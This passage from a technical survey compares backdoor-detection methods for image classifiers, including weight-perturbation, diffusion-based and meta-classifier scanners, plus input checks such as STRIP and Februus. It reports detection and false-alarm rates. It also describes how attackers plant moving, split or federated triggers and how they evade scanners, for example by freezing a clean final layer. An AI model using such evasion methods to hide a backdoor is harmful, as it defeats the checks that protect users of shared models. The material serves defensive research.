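| Clean | 0 | 0 |
| Patch | 5 | 18 |
| Blended noise | 0 | 20 |
| Warp | 7 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 19 | 20 |
| Reduced colour levels | 20 | 20 |

Other studies found that BTI-DBF handles blended triggers poorly. In *REFINE* (2025), it reconstructed a patch well, but its reconstruction of a blended trigger looked very different from the real one. When Xu and colleagues used BTI-DBF to try to remove a blended trigger from a network, the trigger still worked 100% of the time afterwards.

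*Checkerboard* (2026) tested BTI-DBF on a dense pattern covering the entire image. The altered images were spread about evenly over the classes on both CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, so no class stood out as the target. The suggested explanation is that BTI-DBF relies on separating the trigger from the image's content, and this pattern overlaps the content everywhere. The test followed the original BTI-DBF paper, so the version with the mask penalty might do better.

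### BAN: disturbing the network's weights

BAN, the scanner that Xu and colleagues propose, doesn't reconstruct a trigger as an image at all. It works in three steps:

1. Multiply each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to make the network misclassify clean images as often as possible. On CIFAR-10, the numbers can differ from 1 by up to 0.3.
2. Find a mask over the internal signals with the corrected BTI-DBF objective, and keep only the leftover signals.
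3. Run clean images through the disturbed network using those signals, and flag the network if the predictions pile up in one class.

Disturbing a clean network's weights should spread its errors over many classes. In a backdoored network, the disturbance tends to activate a shortcut to the attacker's target class, even though none of the images contains the trigger.

Xu and colleagues compared six scanners on CIFAR-10 with three types of network. Adding the three types together gives 60 networks for each column:

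| Scanner | Clean: false alarms | Patch | Blended noise | Warp | Input-aware | Reduced colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| TABOR | 0 | 56 | 59 | 27 | 0 | 11 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF with penalty | 9 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

BAN has the best overall record. It flagged none of the 60 clean networks, but with so few networks the true false-alarm rate could still be around 5%. It did worst on blended noise, where the much older Neural Cleanse did slightly better.

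The average accuracies that Xu and colleagues report are harder to interpret because clean networks count only as much as each of the five attacks. A scanner that flagged every network as backdoored would score 83.3%, even though it couldn't tell clean networks from backdoored ones. FeatureRE averaged 72.5% and UNICORN 78.6%, both below that score. BTI-DBF with the penalty averaged 86.4%, and BAN averaged 97.2%.

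FeatureRE's results here are also much worse than in its own paper. Some of the difference may come from the changed settings, but FeatureRE may also have selected the wrong signals. Its repair method reverses the sign of the signals it selected, which should disable the backdoor if they are the right ones. When Xu and colleagues tried this, the backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero for warps and input-aware triggers, but stayed at 99.8% for patches and 98.1% for reduced colour levels.

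BAN's settings may also need careful tuning on new data, because a small change in the weight of the mask penalty can produce a very different mask. The weight is 0.75 on CIFAR-10. In one example from Xu and colleagues, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the sum of the mask's values from 7,898 to 597. Still, BAN also worked on larger images, detecting all 40 networks with warps or input-aware triggers on two versions of ImageNet, with no false alarms among 20 clean networks.

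### DISTIL: searching with an image generator

In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) try to avoid false triggers by searching with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic image over many small steps.

DISTIL takes a source class s and a target class t. At each of 50 steps, it nudges the developing image in the direction that increases

log f(t) − log f(s)

where f(t) and f(s) are the suspect network's probabilities for the two classes. It also adds random noise at every step, so that the search favours patterns that survive small disturbances. If the network doesn't classify the finished image as t with high confidence, DISTIL starts again, up to five times.

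This part needs no clean data, but computing the final score does. DISTIL adds the finished pattern to held-out images from the source class and measures how far the network's predictions shift from s to t. The network's score is the highest score for any pair of classes.

The generator seems to matter a lot. On round 11 of the TrojAI competition, DISTIL scored 80.4%, but a version that searched pixels directly scored 57.4%, even though it had clean images.

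The largest test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, with 11 attacks on each of three datasets. BackdoorBench had only one clean network for each architecture, so Mirzaei and colleagues used 100 different clean ones. DISTIL's accuracy averaged 88.5%, about seven percentage points above BTI-DBF's. On CIFAR-10, it was 94.9% for patches, 93.4% for blends and 93.2% for input-aware triggers. It was lowest for warps, at 84.4%, compared with 86.8% for BTI-DBF. DISTIL may do worse on warps because it still adds the same pattern to every image.

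Mirzaei and colleagues don't give separate detection and false-alarm rates, so a score of 88.5% could include many false alarms or many misses. They also report that BTI-DBF was 85.7% accurate on blended triggers, which is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' finding that the original version missed all 20 networks backdoored with such triggers. The two studies used different networks and blended pictures, which suggests that scores on blended triggers depend heavily on the particular blend.

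Rounds 4 and 11 of TrojAI both include some position-dependent triggers. DISTIL scored 84.6% and 80.4% on these rounds, compared with 79.3% and 61.7% for K-Arm. K-Arm did better on rounds 0, 1 and 3, where most of the triggers suit a patch search. Rounds 4 and 11 also contain filters and other conditional triggers, so DISTIL's lead there can't be attributed to how it handles position. The supplement to *DISTIL* labels the same figures as AUROC rather than accuracy, which makes them hard to compare with other studies.

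Searching every pair of classes is slow. A round 11 network can have 130 classes, which gives 16,770 ordered pairs, and a scan took 14.4 hours on average. A faster version tries only one source class per target, the one whose internal signals are least similar. It cut the time to 0.2 hours but scored 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points lower on the six rounds tested.

Mirzaei and colleagues also adapted DISTIL to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. The adapted search also tries to push the centres of the boxes towards a randomly chosen corner of the image, and the score includes how far the boxes move. Some backdoors, such as those that only change an object's label, need not move the boxes. DISTIL's accuracy on TrojAI's object detectors was 63.7%, compared with 54.3% for the next best method, Hu and colleagues' topological search, and 51.1% for Neural Cleanse. If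 about half of the detectors were backdoored, 63.7% is a modest improvement on guessing.

### Triggers in several pieces

Most of the attacks used to test these newer methods change the whole image or a single patch. The main exception is Xu and colleagues' test with an attack called Adap-Blend. The attacker cuts a trigger picture into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each poisoned training image. To activate the backdoor, the attacker blends the whole picture into an image.

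All six scanners flagged most of the backdoored networks. UNICORN, BTI-DBF with the penalty and BAN each flagged 20 of 20, Neural Cleanse 18, FeatureRE 17 and TABOR 15. On 20 clean networks of the same type, UNICORN raised 6 false alarms and FeatureRE 2, while the others raised none. The trigger is somewhat uncertain because the results table lists the attack as Adap-Patch, a name that normally refers to a related attack with several small patches, but both attacks use multi-part triggers.

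The way this backdoor is trained probably makes it easier to find. Each poisoned image contains only half of the pieces, and which half varies, so the network learns to respond to many incomplete versions of the trigger. A scanner can succeed by finding any one of them. The result therefore doesn't show that these methods can find a trigger that works only when every piece is present.

Composite triggers are closer to that harder case, because the attacker wants the network to respond to a combination of ordinary features and not to any one alone. FeatureRE, UNICORN, BAN and DISTIL have no published results on the composite networks that EX-RAY's developers scanned. FeatureRE's redrawing network could in principle produce several separate pieces, since nothing in its objective favours a single patch, but its limit on how much the image changes might still prevent it from adding a whole second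 object.

### Triggers split among participants in training

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. Xie and colleagues introduced a distributed backdoor attack for this setting in 2020. The attacker cuts a trigger into pieces, and each malicious participant trains on only one piece. Once the shared model is in use, the attacker puts the whole trigger on an input.

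A scanner that examines one malicious participant's update needs to find only that participant's piece of the trigger. In the combined model, each piece may still work alone, because the model has learned from examples in which one piece was enough. But combining the updates also dilutes each participant's contribution, so the scanner may have to find several pieces at once. Anyone testing a scanner on this attack should therefore measure how well each piece works alone and how well the whole trigger works.

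Participants can also help one another to detect backdoors. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, study a network of participants that has no central server and exchanges updates directly between neighbours. Their method, ARGUS, compares the triggers that different participants recover from the same update:

1. Each participant searches a neighbour's update for a small trigger, using a few of its own clean images.
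2. If the trigger works often enough, the participant asks the sender's other neighbours what they found.
3. It rejects the update if enough of them recovered a similar trigger.
4. It permanently excludes a sender whose updates keep failing this check.

Comparing participants' triggers helps because their data differ. When an update contains no backdoor, the search may still find a natural trigger, but that trigger depends on the images used, so two participants tend to find different ones. They should find much the same trigger when one was planted. To compare two triggers on CIFAR-10, ARGUS keeps the 51 strongest pixels of each and measures how similar their spatial structure is.

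In the main tests, 2 of 16 participants were malicious. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, the backdoor succeeded 78.0% of the time without a defence and 6.9% with ARGUS. With somewhat more even data, ARGUS cut the rate from 72.4% to 1.7%. It cut the rate to zero on handwritten characters and on small ImageNet pictures.

On CIFAR-10, ARGUS rejected about 80% of malicious updates and 1.1% of honest ones. When the data was very uneven, participants rejected 82% of all updates without the comparison between neighbours. With the comparison, they rejected 14%, about as many as a defence given the attackers' identities.

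These attackers all trained on the same undivided trigger, a 3×3 square (6×6 for the ImageNet pictures) in the bottom-right corner. Splitting the trigger would not necessarily defeat ARGUS, because ARGUS compares different searches of one sender's update, not updates from different senders. If a malicious participant trained on only one piece, all its neighbours should recover that piece.

The comparison could fail if a sender's model responds to several pieces of the trigger, perhaps because it includes updates from other attackers. One neighbour might then recover the top-left piece and another the bottom-right, and ARGUS could wrongly conclude from the mismatch that the alarm was false. A position-variant trigger causes the same problem, since two neighbours could recover the same square in different places. A similarity measure that ignored position would help with the moving square but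 not with pieces that look different.

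## Scanning a model without reconstructing its trigger

A scanner can check whether a network resembles a clean one without inferring the trigger's appearance or location. It can examine the network's weights, its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, or its internal signals. This requires a standard for what clean networks look like, and setting one usually takes a collection of similar networks.

### MNTD: a classifier for networks

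Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, treat detection as an ordinary classification problem in which each example is a whole network. Their method, MNTD, has four steps:

1. Train 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks for the same task as the suspect network. Each backdoored one gets its own random trigger, target class and share of poisoned data.
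2. Give every network the same ten inputs and record its output probabilities. With ten classes, this gives 100 numbers per network.
3. Train a small second network to tell from those numbers whether a network is backdoored, and adjust the ten inputs at the same time to make them more revealing.
4. Give the ten inputs to the suspect network and pass its 100 numbers to the second network.

The inputs start as random noise, and none of them has to contain the suspect's trigger. The reference networks can be much less accurate than the suspect. For CIFAR-10, the defender had 2% of the training data, and the clean reference networks were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean networks under test.

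On CIFAR-10, MNTD had an AUROC of 0.92 for small patches and 0.95 for random patterns blended faintly over the whole image. Neural Cleanse scored 0.54 and 0.57 on the same networks. Spreading the trigger out therefore did not make it harder for MNTD to detect. Each network's patch had a single, randomly chosen position, so this test did not cover triggers that move.

MNTD needs both backdoored and clean networks for training. A version trained only on clean networks scored 0.64 for the patches and 0.74 for the blends.

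### MNTD on triggers that move

Salem and colleagues tested MNTD on their CIFAR-10 models, in which the trigger's pattern and location both vary and every class has a backdoor. They trained 50 versions of MNTD's classifier and used the default threshold, the median score of the reference networks.

| Attack | Average score | Classifiers that flagged the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 67.08 | not reported |
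| Random Backdoor | 3.05 | 98% |
| BaN | 0.54 | 74% |
| c-BaN | 1.47 | 98% |

Salem and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that their attacks are stealthier. But the score has no fixed scale, and most of the classifiers still scored the models above the threshold. When the attacker trained a c-BaN model taking the detector into account, only 2% of the classifiers flagged it.

Each percentage is the share of classifiers that agreed about a model, not a detection rate over many models, and no false-alarm rate is given. A useless classifier would put about half of all networks above the median, clean or not, so 74% is weaker evidence than it looks. The 98% figures are more encouraging, but they also need to be compared with results for clean networks. The fall in score can't be attributed to movement, because the models differed from ordinary ones in three ways.

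MNTD did much worse in a later test in *BARBIE*, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, where it was trained on 512 clean and 512 backdoored networks. For patches on CIFAR-10, it flagged 41% of the backdoored networks and 59% of the clean ones. In nearly all the paper's tests, MNTD's two rates add up to about 100%, as they would if the threshold were the median score in a test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks. A different threshold could change the balance between misses and false alarms, but MNTD ranked more clean networks than backdoored ones in the more suspicious half. The CIFAR-10 networks were VGG-16s, so MNTD may not work as well on deeper networks.

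### BARBIE: how strongly one class overrides another

BARBIE, a scanner Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is based on latent separability, the tendency of triggered images to produce different internal signals from clean ones. Because attackers can train a network to bring the two sets of signals closer together, BARBIE measures how strongly the signals for one class override those for another, rather than the distance between triggered and clean signals.

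It cuts the network near the middle and uses only the second half, C, so it needs no images. For each class, it searches for internal signals that make C choose that class. Then it takes the signals v_b for one class, b, and mixes in the signals v_k for another, k, until the answer changes:

score(b → k) = the smallest β for which C((1 − β)\*v_b + β\*v_k) gives k

If "deer" signals must make up 70% of the mix before the answer changes from "plane" to "deer", the score is 0.7. Zhang and colleagues call this the relative competition score. They find v_b with a separate search that also pushes the signals away from every other class, which is meant to bring out any backdoor signals.

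A backdoor can raise or lower the target class's score. In a trial with real triggered images, that score averaged about 0.5 in a clean network and 0.65 with an ordinary patch trigger, whose signals override almost anything. It averaged 0.17 when each image had its own trigger, because signals made for one image have little effect on others.

BARBIE calculates the score for every pair of classes, along with averages and measures of how the scores are distributed. It records the range of each measure in known clean networks, widens those ranges, and flags a network whose measures fall outside them. Without the widening, BARBIE flagged between 16% and 22% of clean networks.

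Zhang and colleagues used 200 backdoored networks for each trigger and dataset, and 200 clean networks for each dataset. They used 30% of the clean networks to set the ranges. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Trigger | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several small patches | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
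| Blended picture | 100% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Blended picture, trained in pieces | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Photo filter | 98.0% | 96.8% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Combined features of two classes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different trigger for each image | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean networks flagged | 2.3% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |

Backdoors that affect only one source class were harder to find. For blended triggers of this type on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 84%.

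BARBIE's false-alarm rates may not hold on other networks. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that BARBIE flagged 88% of their backdoored networks but also 59% of their clean ones. For VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, which Zhang and colleagues had also tested, it flagged 1 of 20 clean networks, close to the original rate. For GoogLeNet networks on traffic signs, which they had also tested, it flagged 15 of 20 clean networks, compared with 0.3% originally.

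Yu, Yin and colleagues suggest that their clean networks varied more because each started from different random weights. Another likely reason is that they had fewer clean networks to set the ranges. Zhang and colleagues had 60 for each dataset, while Yu, Yin and colleagues had about 150 for 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, which is seven or eight per combination. Zhang and colleagues found that false alarms fall sharply as the number of clean reference networks grows.

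### DFBScanner: reading the final layer

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, introduced a scanner that reads only the weights of the final layer. In that layer, each class has its own list of weights, w, and one extra number, its bias b. If f is the list of internal signals that an image produces, the class's score is

w·f + b

and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A backdoor has to make the target class win whenever the trigger appears, and training can achieve this by enlarging the target's weights, adjusting a few of them, or raising its bias. In one ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, for example, the target class stood out for its bias but not for its average weight.

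DFBScanner selects from 62 measures, including a class's average weight, its bias and how much its weights differ from those of other classes. It averages the selected measures to give each class a suspicion score, then uses cosine similarity to compare the pattern of scores with the average pattern in clean networks. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two patterns have the same proportions. Suppose the four classes of a small network normally score 0.5 each. If one class scores 0.9 and the others 0.3, the similarity drops to 0.87. DFBScanner flags a network whose similarity is below a threshold and identifies the highest-scoring class as the probable target.

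The developers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the measures and thresholds, with separate settings for each combination of dataset and architecture. They then tested DFBScanner on 382 clean networks and 4,320 backdoored with ten attacks, including patches, blends and warps. It detected 97.2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 4.2% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per network. The 0.95% false-alarm rate in the paper's abstract comes from a smaller test, in which DFBScanner flagged 2 of 210 clean networks. In that test, Neural Cleanse detected 45% of the backdoored networks and flagged 14% of the clean ones.

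On CIFAR-10, the detection rate ranged from 100% for ResNet-18 to 66% for a small convolutional network. The small network ends in two fully connected layers, and the developers think the backdoor's mark is weaker in the last one because it is spread over both.

An attacker can evade DFBScanner by copying the final layer from a clean network and freezing it while training the backdoor into the other layers. This cut the detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs.

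HTell, the scanner that Yu, Yin and colleagues propose, feeds random numbers into the network's last block and checks whether the outputs favour one class. It detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored networks and flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones. The frozen-layer attack also defeated HTell, while reducing clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Feeding the random numbers in one layer earlier raised the detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 10.7% to 92.1%.

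### Does the trigger's place or spread matter?

The papers on BARBIE, DFBScanner and HTell give no detection rates by trigger location, and none tests a network whose trigger patch can appear in different places. Movement may matter less for these methods than for trigger reconstruction, because many networks average over the whole image before the final layer. A patch that works in hundreds of places might therefore affect that layer in much the same way as one that works only in a single corner. But the only direct evidence on moving triggers is Salem and colleagues' test of MNTD.

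DFBScanner and HTell have both been tested on patches that differ between networks. Each test used 360 backdoored networks and eight patches of various sizes, positions and colours. DFBScanner detected 332 of the networks and HTell 354. Of the 28 that DFBScanner missed, 24 were small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the architecture seems to have mattered more than the patch. The HTell test did not include networks of this type.

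The detection rate of MM-BD, an older scanner designed for any type of trigger, varied widely with the patch. On CIFAR-10, it detected at least 16 of 20 networks backdoored with one patch but only 4 of 20 with another. The patches differed in size, position and colour, so these results can't isolate the effect of position.

DFBScanner and HTell each detected all 44 networks backdoored with Adap-Patch, whose trigger consists of several small patches. HTell also detected 43 of 44 networks backdoored with LOTUS, which divides the images into groups and gives each group a different trigger. A simpler scanner called DQ, which checks only the average weight of each class, detected 43 of 44 networks with Adap-Patch but only 6 of 44 with LOTUS. A scanner's detection rate can depend on the attacker's choice of trigger even if the scanner never looks for the trigger, because different triggers change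 the weights in different ways.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models with an available reference set. On large, complex models, the backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to stand out statistically. Trigger reconstruction took much more computing power, but the researchers call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially for larger models.

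This is less favourable to weight analysis than DFBScanner's results, which include a 96.8% detection rate on vision transformers. TrojAI also covered language models, which can be far larger than any image classifier in the DFBScanner test. TrojAI's organisers withheld the test networks from the competing teams, whereas DFBScanner's developers trained both the reference and test networks themselves, largely with the same software and settings. DFBScanner's detection rate could well be lower on networks from an unfamiliar source.

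Reese and colleagues also report that detectors transferred poorly between domains. A technique that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work. This finding is about types of model and doesn't show how well a detector works on an unfamiliar trigger.

The DFBScanner paper includes a small experiment on that question. When the developers chose the settings using a random half of the attacks, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 88.2%, compared with 91.2% using all the attacks. On the other datasets, the difference was less than two percentage points. Unfamiliar triggers seem to have hurt DFBScanner less than unfamiliar clean networks hurt BARBIE.

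### The price of not looking for a trigger

The need for reference networks is a serious obstacle for someone who has downloaded a single model. Choosing DFBScanner's settings required 1,024 of them, and people often download a model because they can't afford to train even one. Networks trained for a different task are a poor substitute. When Zhang and colleagues used networks trained on pictures of clothing to set BARBIE's ranges for CIFAR-10, BARBIE detected 93.6% of networks with patches but only 50% of those with blended triggers.

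A model-sharing site is in a better position because it may hold many networks of the same design, which it can compare with one another. In a test of this kind, DFBScanner used no labelled references and found 51 of 54 backdoored networks, while flagging none of the 382 clean ones mixed in with them. This comparison should work only while most of the networks in each group are clean.

The other drawback is that an alarm is hard to check. Trigger reconstruction produces a pattern that a person can look at and try on new images. MNTD and BARBIE report only whether the network seems to be backdoored, while DFBScanner and HTell also report a suspected target class. Weight analysis can sometimes recover part of a trigger, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows for language models, but none of these four image scanners does so.

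Suppose a site scans 1,000 networks with DFBScanner and 10 of them are backdoored. At the rates from the larger test, DFBScanner would probably flag all 10 along with about 41 clean networks, and the site couldn't tell from the flags which were backdoored. The site could then try to reconstruct a trigger for each of the 51 flagged networks. Because DFBScanner identifies a suspected class, each network would need one search instead of one per class.

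Finding a small trigger that works on new images would support the alarm, but the network could still have a backdoor if none is found. The site could also retrain the network against a recovered trigger, although Reese and colleagues warn that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem.

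## Inspecting inputs as they arrive

Someone who can't remove a backdoor, or doesn't know whether a model has one, can still check each input before trusting the model's answer. During an attack the trigger is already in the input, so the check doesn't have to search through every possible pattern and position. It may still rely on the trigger being compact or staying in one place, and methods differ a lot in how much they depend on this. They were built for classifiers, which produce less output to examine than models that write out their reasoning.

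Some methods flag suspicious inputs. Others change every input to try to disable any trigger, without deciding whether there is one. How often the attack still succeeds shows how well this second kind works. Its equivalent of a false alarm is a clean image that the network gets wrong because of the change.

### Flipping, shrinking and cropping

A trigger that works in only one place is easy to disable by moving it. Li and colleagues either flip each image left to right or use a method they call ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at random inside a black frame of the original size. Neither method needs clean images or access to the weights. These are their results for a fixed 3×3 square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images:

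| Change to the input | Attack success, VGG-19 | Attack success, ResNet-34 | Clean accuracy, VGG-19 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Flip | 1.1% | 0.8% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| Shrink by 2 pixels | 22.7% | 14.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Shrink by 4 pixels | 1.6% | 1.5% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

Shrinking the image by two pixels leaves nine ways to place it in its frame, one of which puts the trigger back in its corner. Shrinking by four leaves 25. If the trigger worked only in that one placement, it would succeed 11% of the time with two pixels and 4% with four. The measured rates are above 11% for two pixels, probably because the backdoor tolerates a very small shift, and below 4% for four, probably because shrinking also distorts the trigger.

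Flipping lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, while shrinking by four pixels lowers it by 2.7 to 4.3 points. A user could also turn the method into a detector by flagging any image whose answer differs before and after the change, but the false-alarm rate would need measuring.

ShrinkPad fails against the network that Li and colleagues trained on flipped and shrunken triggered images, where the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Attackers who want to use a trigger in the physical world already have a reason to train this way, because a camera never captures the trigger in exactly the same place. Li and colleagues printed triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The specially trained network gave the attacker's answer for all of the photographs, while the ordinary backdoor failed. ShrinkPad may therefore be weakest against the triggers that are most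 useful in the physical world.

Salem and colleagues tried similar changes against their own attacks, whose patches vary in position and pattern. Flipping the images gave a success rate of 93.4% for Random Backdoor, which fills its patches with random values, and 88.6% for c-BaN, which generates a patch for each target answer. Adding a four-pixel border and cropping at random gave rates of 89.2% and 73.2%. Shrinking the images to 16×16 pixels and enlarging them again cut success to between 57% and 67%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 15 percentage points.

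These attacks probably survive flipping because a flip can move the patch from one allowed location to another, and a mirrored random pattern is another random pattern. A c-BaN pattern has to indicate one of ten target answers, so mirroring it could plausibly weaken the attack more.

These changes affect some full-input triggers but not others. Flipping an image reverses a cartoon blended over it, but a sepia tint looks the same wherever the image moves. These defences depend on the trigger having a fixed layout, though it doesn't have to be compact.

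An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, changes the input without moving it. It tends to lose details that were absent from its clean training images. In Li and colleagues' tests, an autoencoder cut the success of the fixed square to 2.1% and 2.7% in the two networks. Salem and colleagues built one that worked against c-BaN on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 theirs reduced the attack's success by only about 25 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points. The two autoencoders were different, so the trigger's movement may not explain the difference in results.

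### Finding the part of the image that decides the answer

SentiNet and Februus, both published in 2020, look for the region of the image that most influenced the network's answer. They use Grad-CAM, which measures how much a small increase in each feature map of a convolutional layer would raise the score for the chosen class. It then adds the maps together, using those amounts as weights, to produce a coarse heat map of the image.

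SentiNet cuts out the connected region with the highest saliency and pastes it onto clean images. If the model's predictions for most of these images change to the same class, the region probably contains a trigger. Februus removes the region, fills the hole with plausible content from a second network, and classifies the repaired image.

Both methods look for the region separately in each image, so the trigger can move between images. The trigger must still be compact enough to cut out, and for SentiNet it must also work on other images.

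Ma and colleagues found that, with four fixed triggers, SentiNet detected 91.5% of triggered traffic signs and 90.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. Their precision figures imply false-alarm rates of about 4% and 3%. SentiNet detected none of the images with input-aware triggers, which consist of scattered pieces.

### Why Februus struggled with moving patches

Salem and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR-10. It cut the success rate of a fixed trigger to 0.25%, but only reduced Random Backdoor's to 80.5%, BaN's to 81.7% and c-BaN's to 72%.

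The Grad-CAM maps that Salem and colleagues made for their own networks highlighted the moving triggers, so Februus should have been able to find them. Several things other than the triggers' movement could explain why it failed.

The published maps show a few examples, and Grad-CAM may miss the trigger in many other images. Grad-CAM may also find the trigger but Februus may not remove enough of it. A task-dependent setting determines which area Februus removes, and Salem and colleagues used ready-made Februus models because the training code was not public. A setting that removes all of one patch might leave the edge of another. That edge could be enough to activate the backdoor if the network has seen so many different patches in training that it responds to almost any patch of noise.

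The repair could even create a new trigger. If a Random Backdoor network responds to any unnatural texture in one of four places, a badly filled hole in one of them might activate the backdoor. This is less likely with c-BaN because its patterns have to identify a particular target class, and Februus did work somewhat better against c-BaN. Repairing the same four places in clean images would show whether the repairs activate the backdoor.

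All three attacks changed the trigger's pattern as well as its position. None used a square that kept the same pattern while moving among the same four places. If Februus could remove such a square, the changing pattern would be the more likely cause of the failures.

### When there is no region to remove

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network to hide a short text, such as the name of the target class, in an image as faint noise. The noise covers the whole image and differs between images. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and 100% on celebrity faces.

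Grad-CAM correctly highlighted a 20×20 square in the corner, even when the attacker blended it in at only 10% strength, but it found no trigger region for the hidden text. Even a perfect map would be of little use to Februus here, because it could not remove most of the noise without removing most of the photograph. In the simple detector described earlier, a full-input trigger still worked about 93% of the time with a quarter of the image restored.

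A SentiNet-style test has a second problem if the trigger works only on its own image. On ImageNet, noise made for one photograph succeeded only 23.3% of the time on another. On faces it succeeded 98.1% of the time, perhaps because aligned faces look alike. Since the whole noise pattern transfers so well between faces, the main obstacle there would be that the trigger is spread out.

A trigger made of several pieces should cause problems for SentiNet if the backdoor needs every piece, and for Februus if any one piece is enough. Suppose a face recogniser's backdoor responds only to a hat and a bow tie together. SentiNet might paste just the hat onto clean images, which would have no effect, while Februus could disable the trigger by removing either item. If either item works alone, SentiNet needs to find only one, but Februus has to remove both.

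### STRIP: does the answer survive blending?

STRIP checks an incoming image without searching it for a trigger region. It blends the image with many clean images, one at a time, and records the network's class probabilities for each blend. A blend of a plane and a frog should produce an uncertain prediction. If the plane image carries a strong trigger for "deer", the network will keep classifying the blends as "deer" whatever the other image shows.

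STRIP measures this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where the sum covers the probabilities p of all the classes. If one of ten classes has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, H is about 0.11. If two classes have a probability of 0.5 each, it is 1, and if all ten are equally likely, it is 3.32. STRIP averages H over the blends and flags the image if the average is below a threshold chosen on clean images.

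Moving the trigger shouldn't defeat STRIP, because blending leaves the trigger where the attacker put it and the test doesn't compare the trigger's position across inputs. Detection doesn't require a compact trigger either, but the trigger must work on top of other images and remain strong enough after blending to activate the backdoor.

Salem and colleagues nevertheless report that c-BaN can evade STRIP, but for this test they trained the networks on triggers at half the usual strength to make them more sensitive to blending. A blend that gives both images equal weight then reduces the trigger to a quarter of its usual strength. In a separate experiment, c-BaN's success rate began to fall when they trained it on triggers below half strength.

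On handwritten digits, they also moved the four allowed locations to the middle of the image. The corners are always black in these images, so blending would have put nothing on top of a trigger there. A trigger's position can therefore affect STRIP, depending on what the other images contain at that spot.

Salem and colleagues also plot the entropy only for the target classes on which c-BaN did best. The entropies of triggered and clean images overlapped for some targets, and they report no overall detection or false-alarm rate. They point out that an attacker can keep generating new patterns until STRIP accepts one. This is a weakness, although a series of flagged inputs might alert the defender.

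A trigger that works on only one image is a bigger problem for STRIP than one that moves. In the input-aware attack that Ma and colleagues studied, the CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 88.6% of images carrying a trigger made for a different image. Blending changes the image the trigger was made for, so it can stop the trigger from working. STRIP's F1 fell from 91.7% for fixed triggers to 28.3% for input-aware ones.

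In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite, with STRIP reaching an AUROC of 0.987 against the same type of attack on the same dataset. They report the attack's success rate but not how often a trigger works on the wrong image. If their triggers worked on many images, they would have behaved more like an ordinary trigger, which might explain the difference. STRIP also did surprisingly badly on a fixed patch in their CIFAR-10 test, with an AUROC of 0.641. A low score for a moving trigger therefore means little unless the same study tests a comparable fixed one.

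### Swapping the centre of the image

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, swap parts of images instead of blending them. Their detector needs only the network's answers and 30 clean images for its basic training. It runs three kinds of test:

- It pastes the centre of the suspect image onto each clean image, then counts how many take on the suspect's answer and how many keep their own.
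- It pastes the centre of each clean image onto the suspect image, then counts how often the suspect's answer stays the same and how often it changes to the clean image's answer.
- It adds random noise to the suspect image and counts how often the answer stays the same.

Each of the two swaps gives two measures, and the noise test gives one. The detector repeats the swaps with 16 sizes of central region and the noise test with 16 strengths. For each measure, a program trained on the clean images scores how unusual the results are, and another program combines the five scores.

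The two swaps complement each other when the trigger's position is unknown. The first carries a trigger near the centre onto the clean images, while the second leaves a trigger near the edge in the suspect image. For example, if an image with a trigger in its corner is still classified as "stop" after the detector replaces its centre with those of 30 other signs, something outside the centre must be determining the classification.

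The table compares the detector with STRIP. The last two columns are for Fu and colleagues' detector, with a threshold they chose using another 100 clean images.

| Trigger and images | STRIP, AUROC | Fu and colleagues, AUROC | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed white square, traffic signs | 0.932 | 0.969 | 98.1% | 3.0% |
| Moving trigger, traffic signs | 0.845 | 0.988 | 99.8% | 1.0% |
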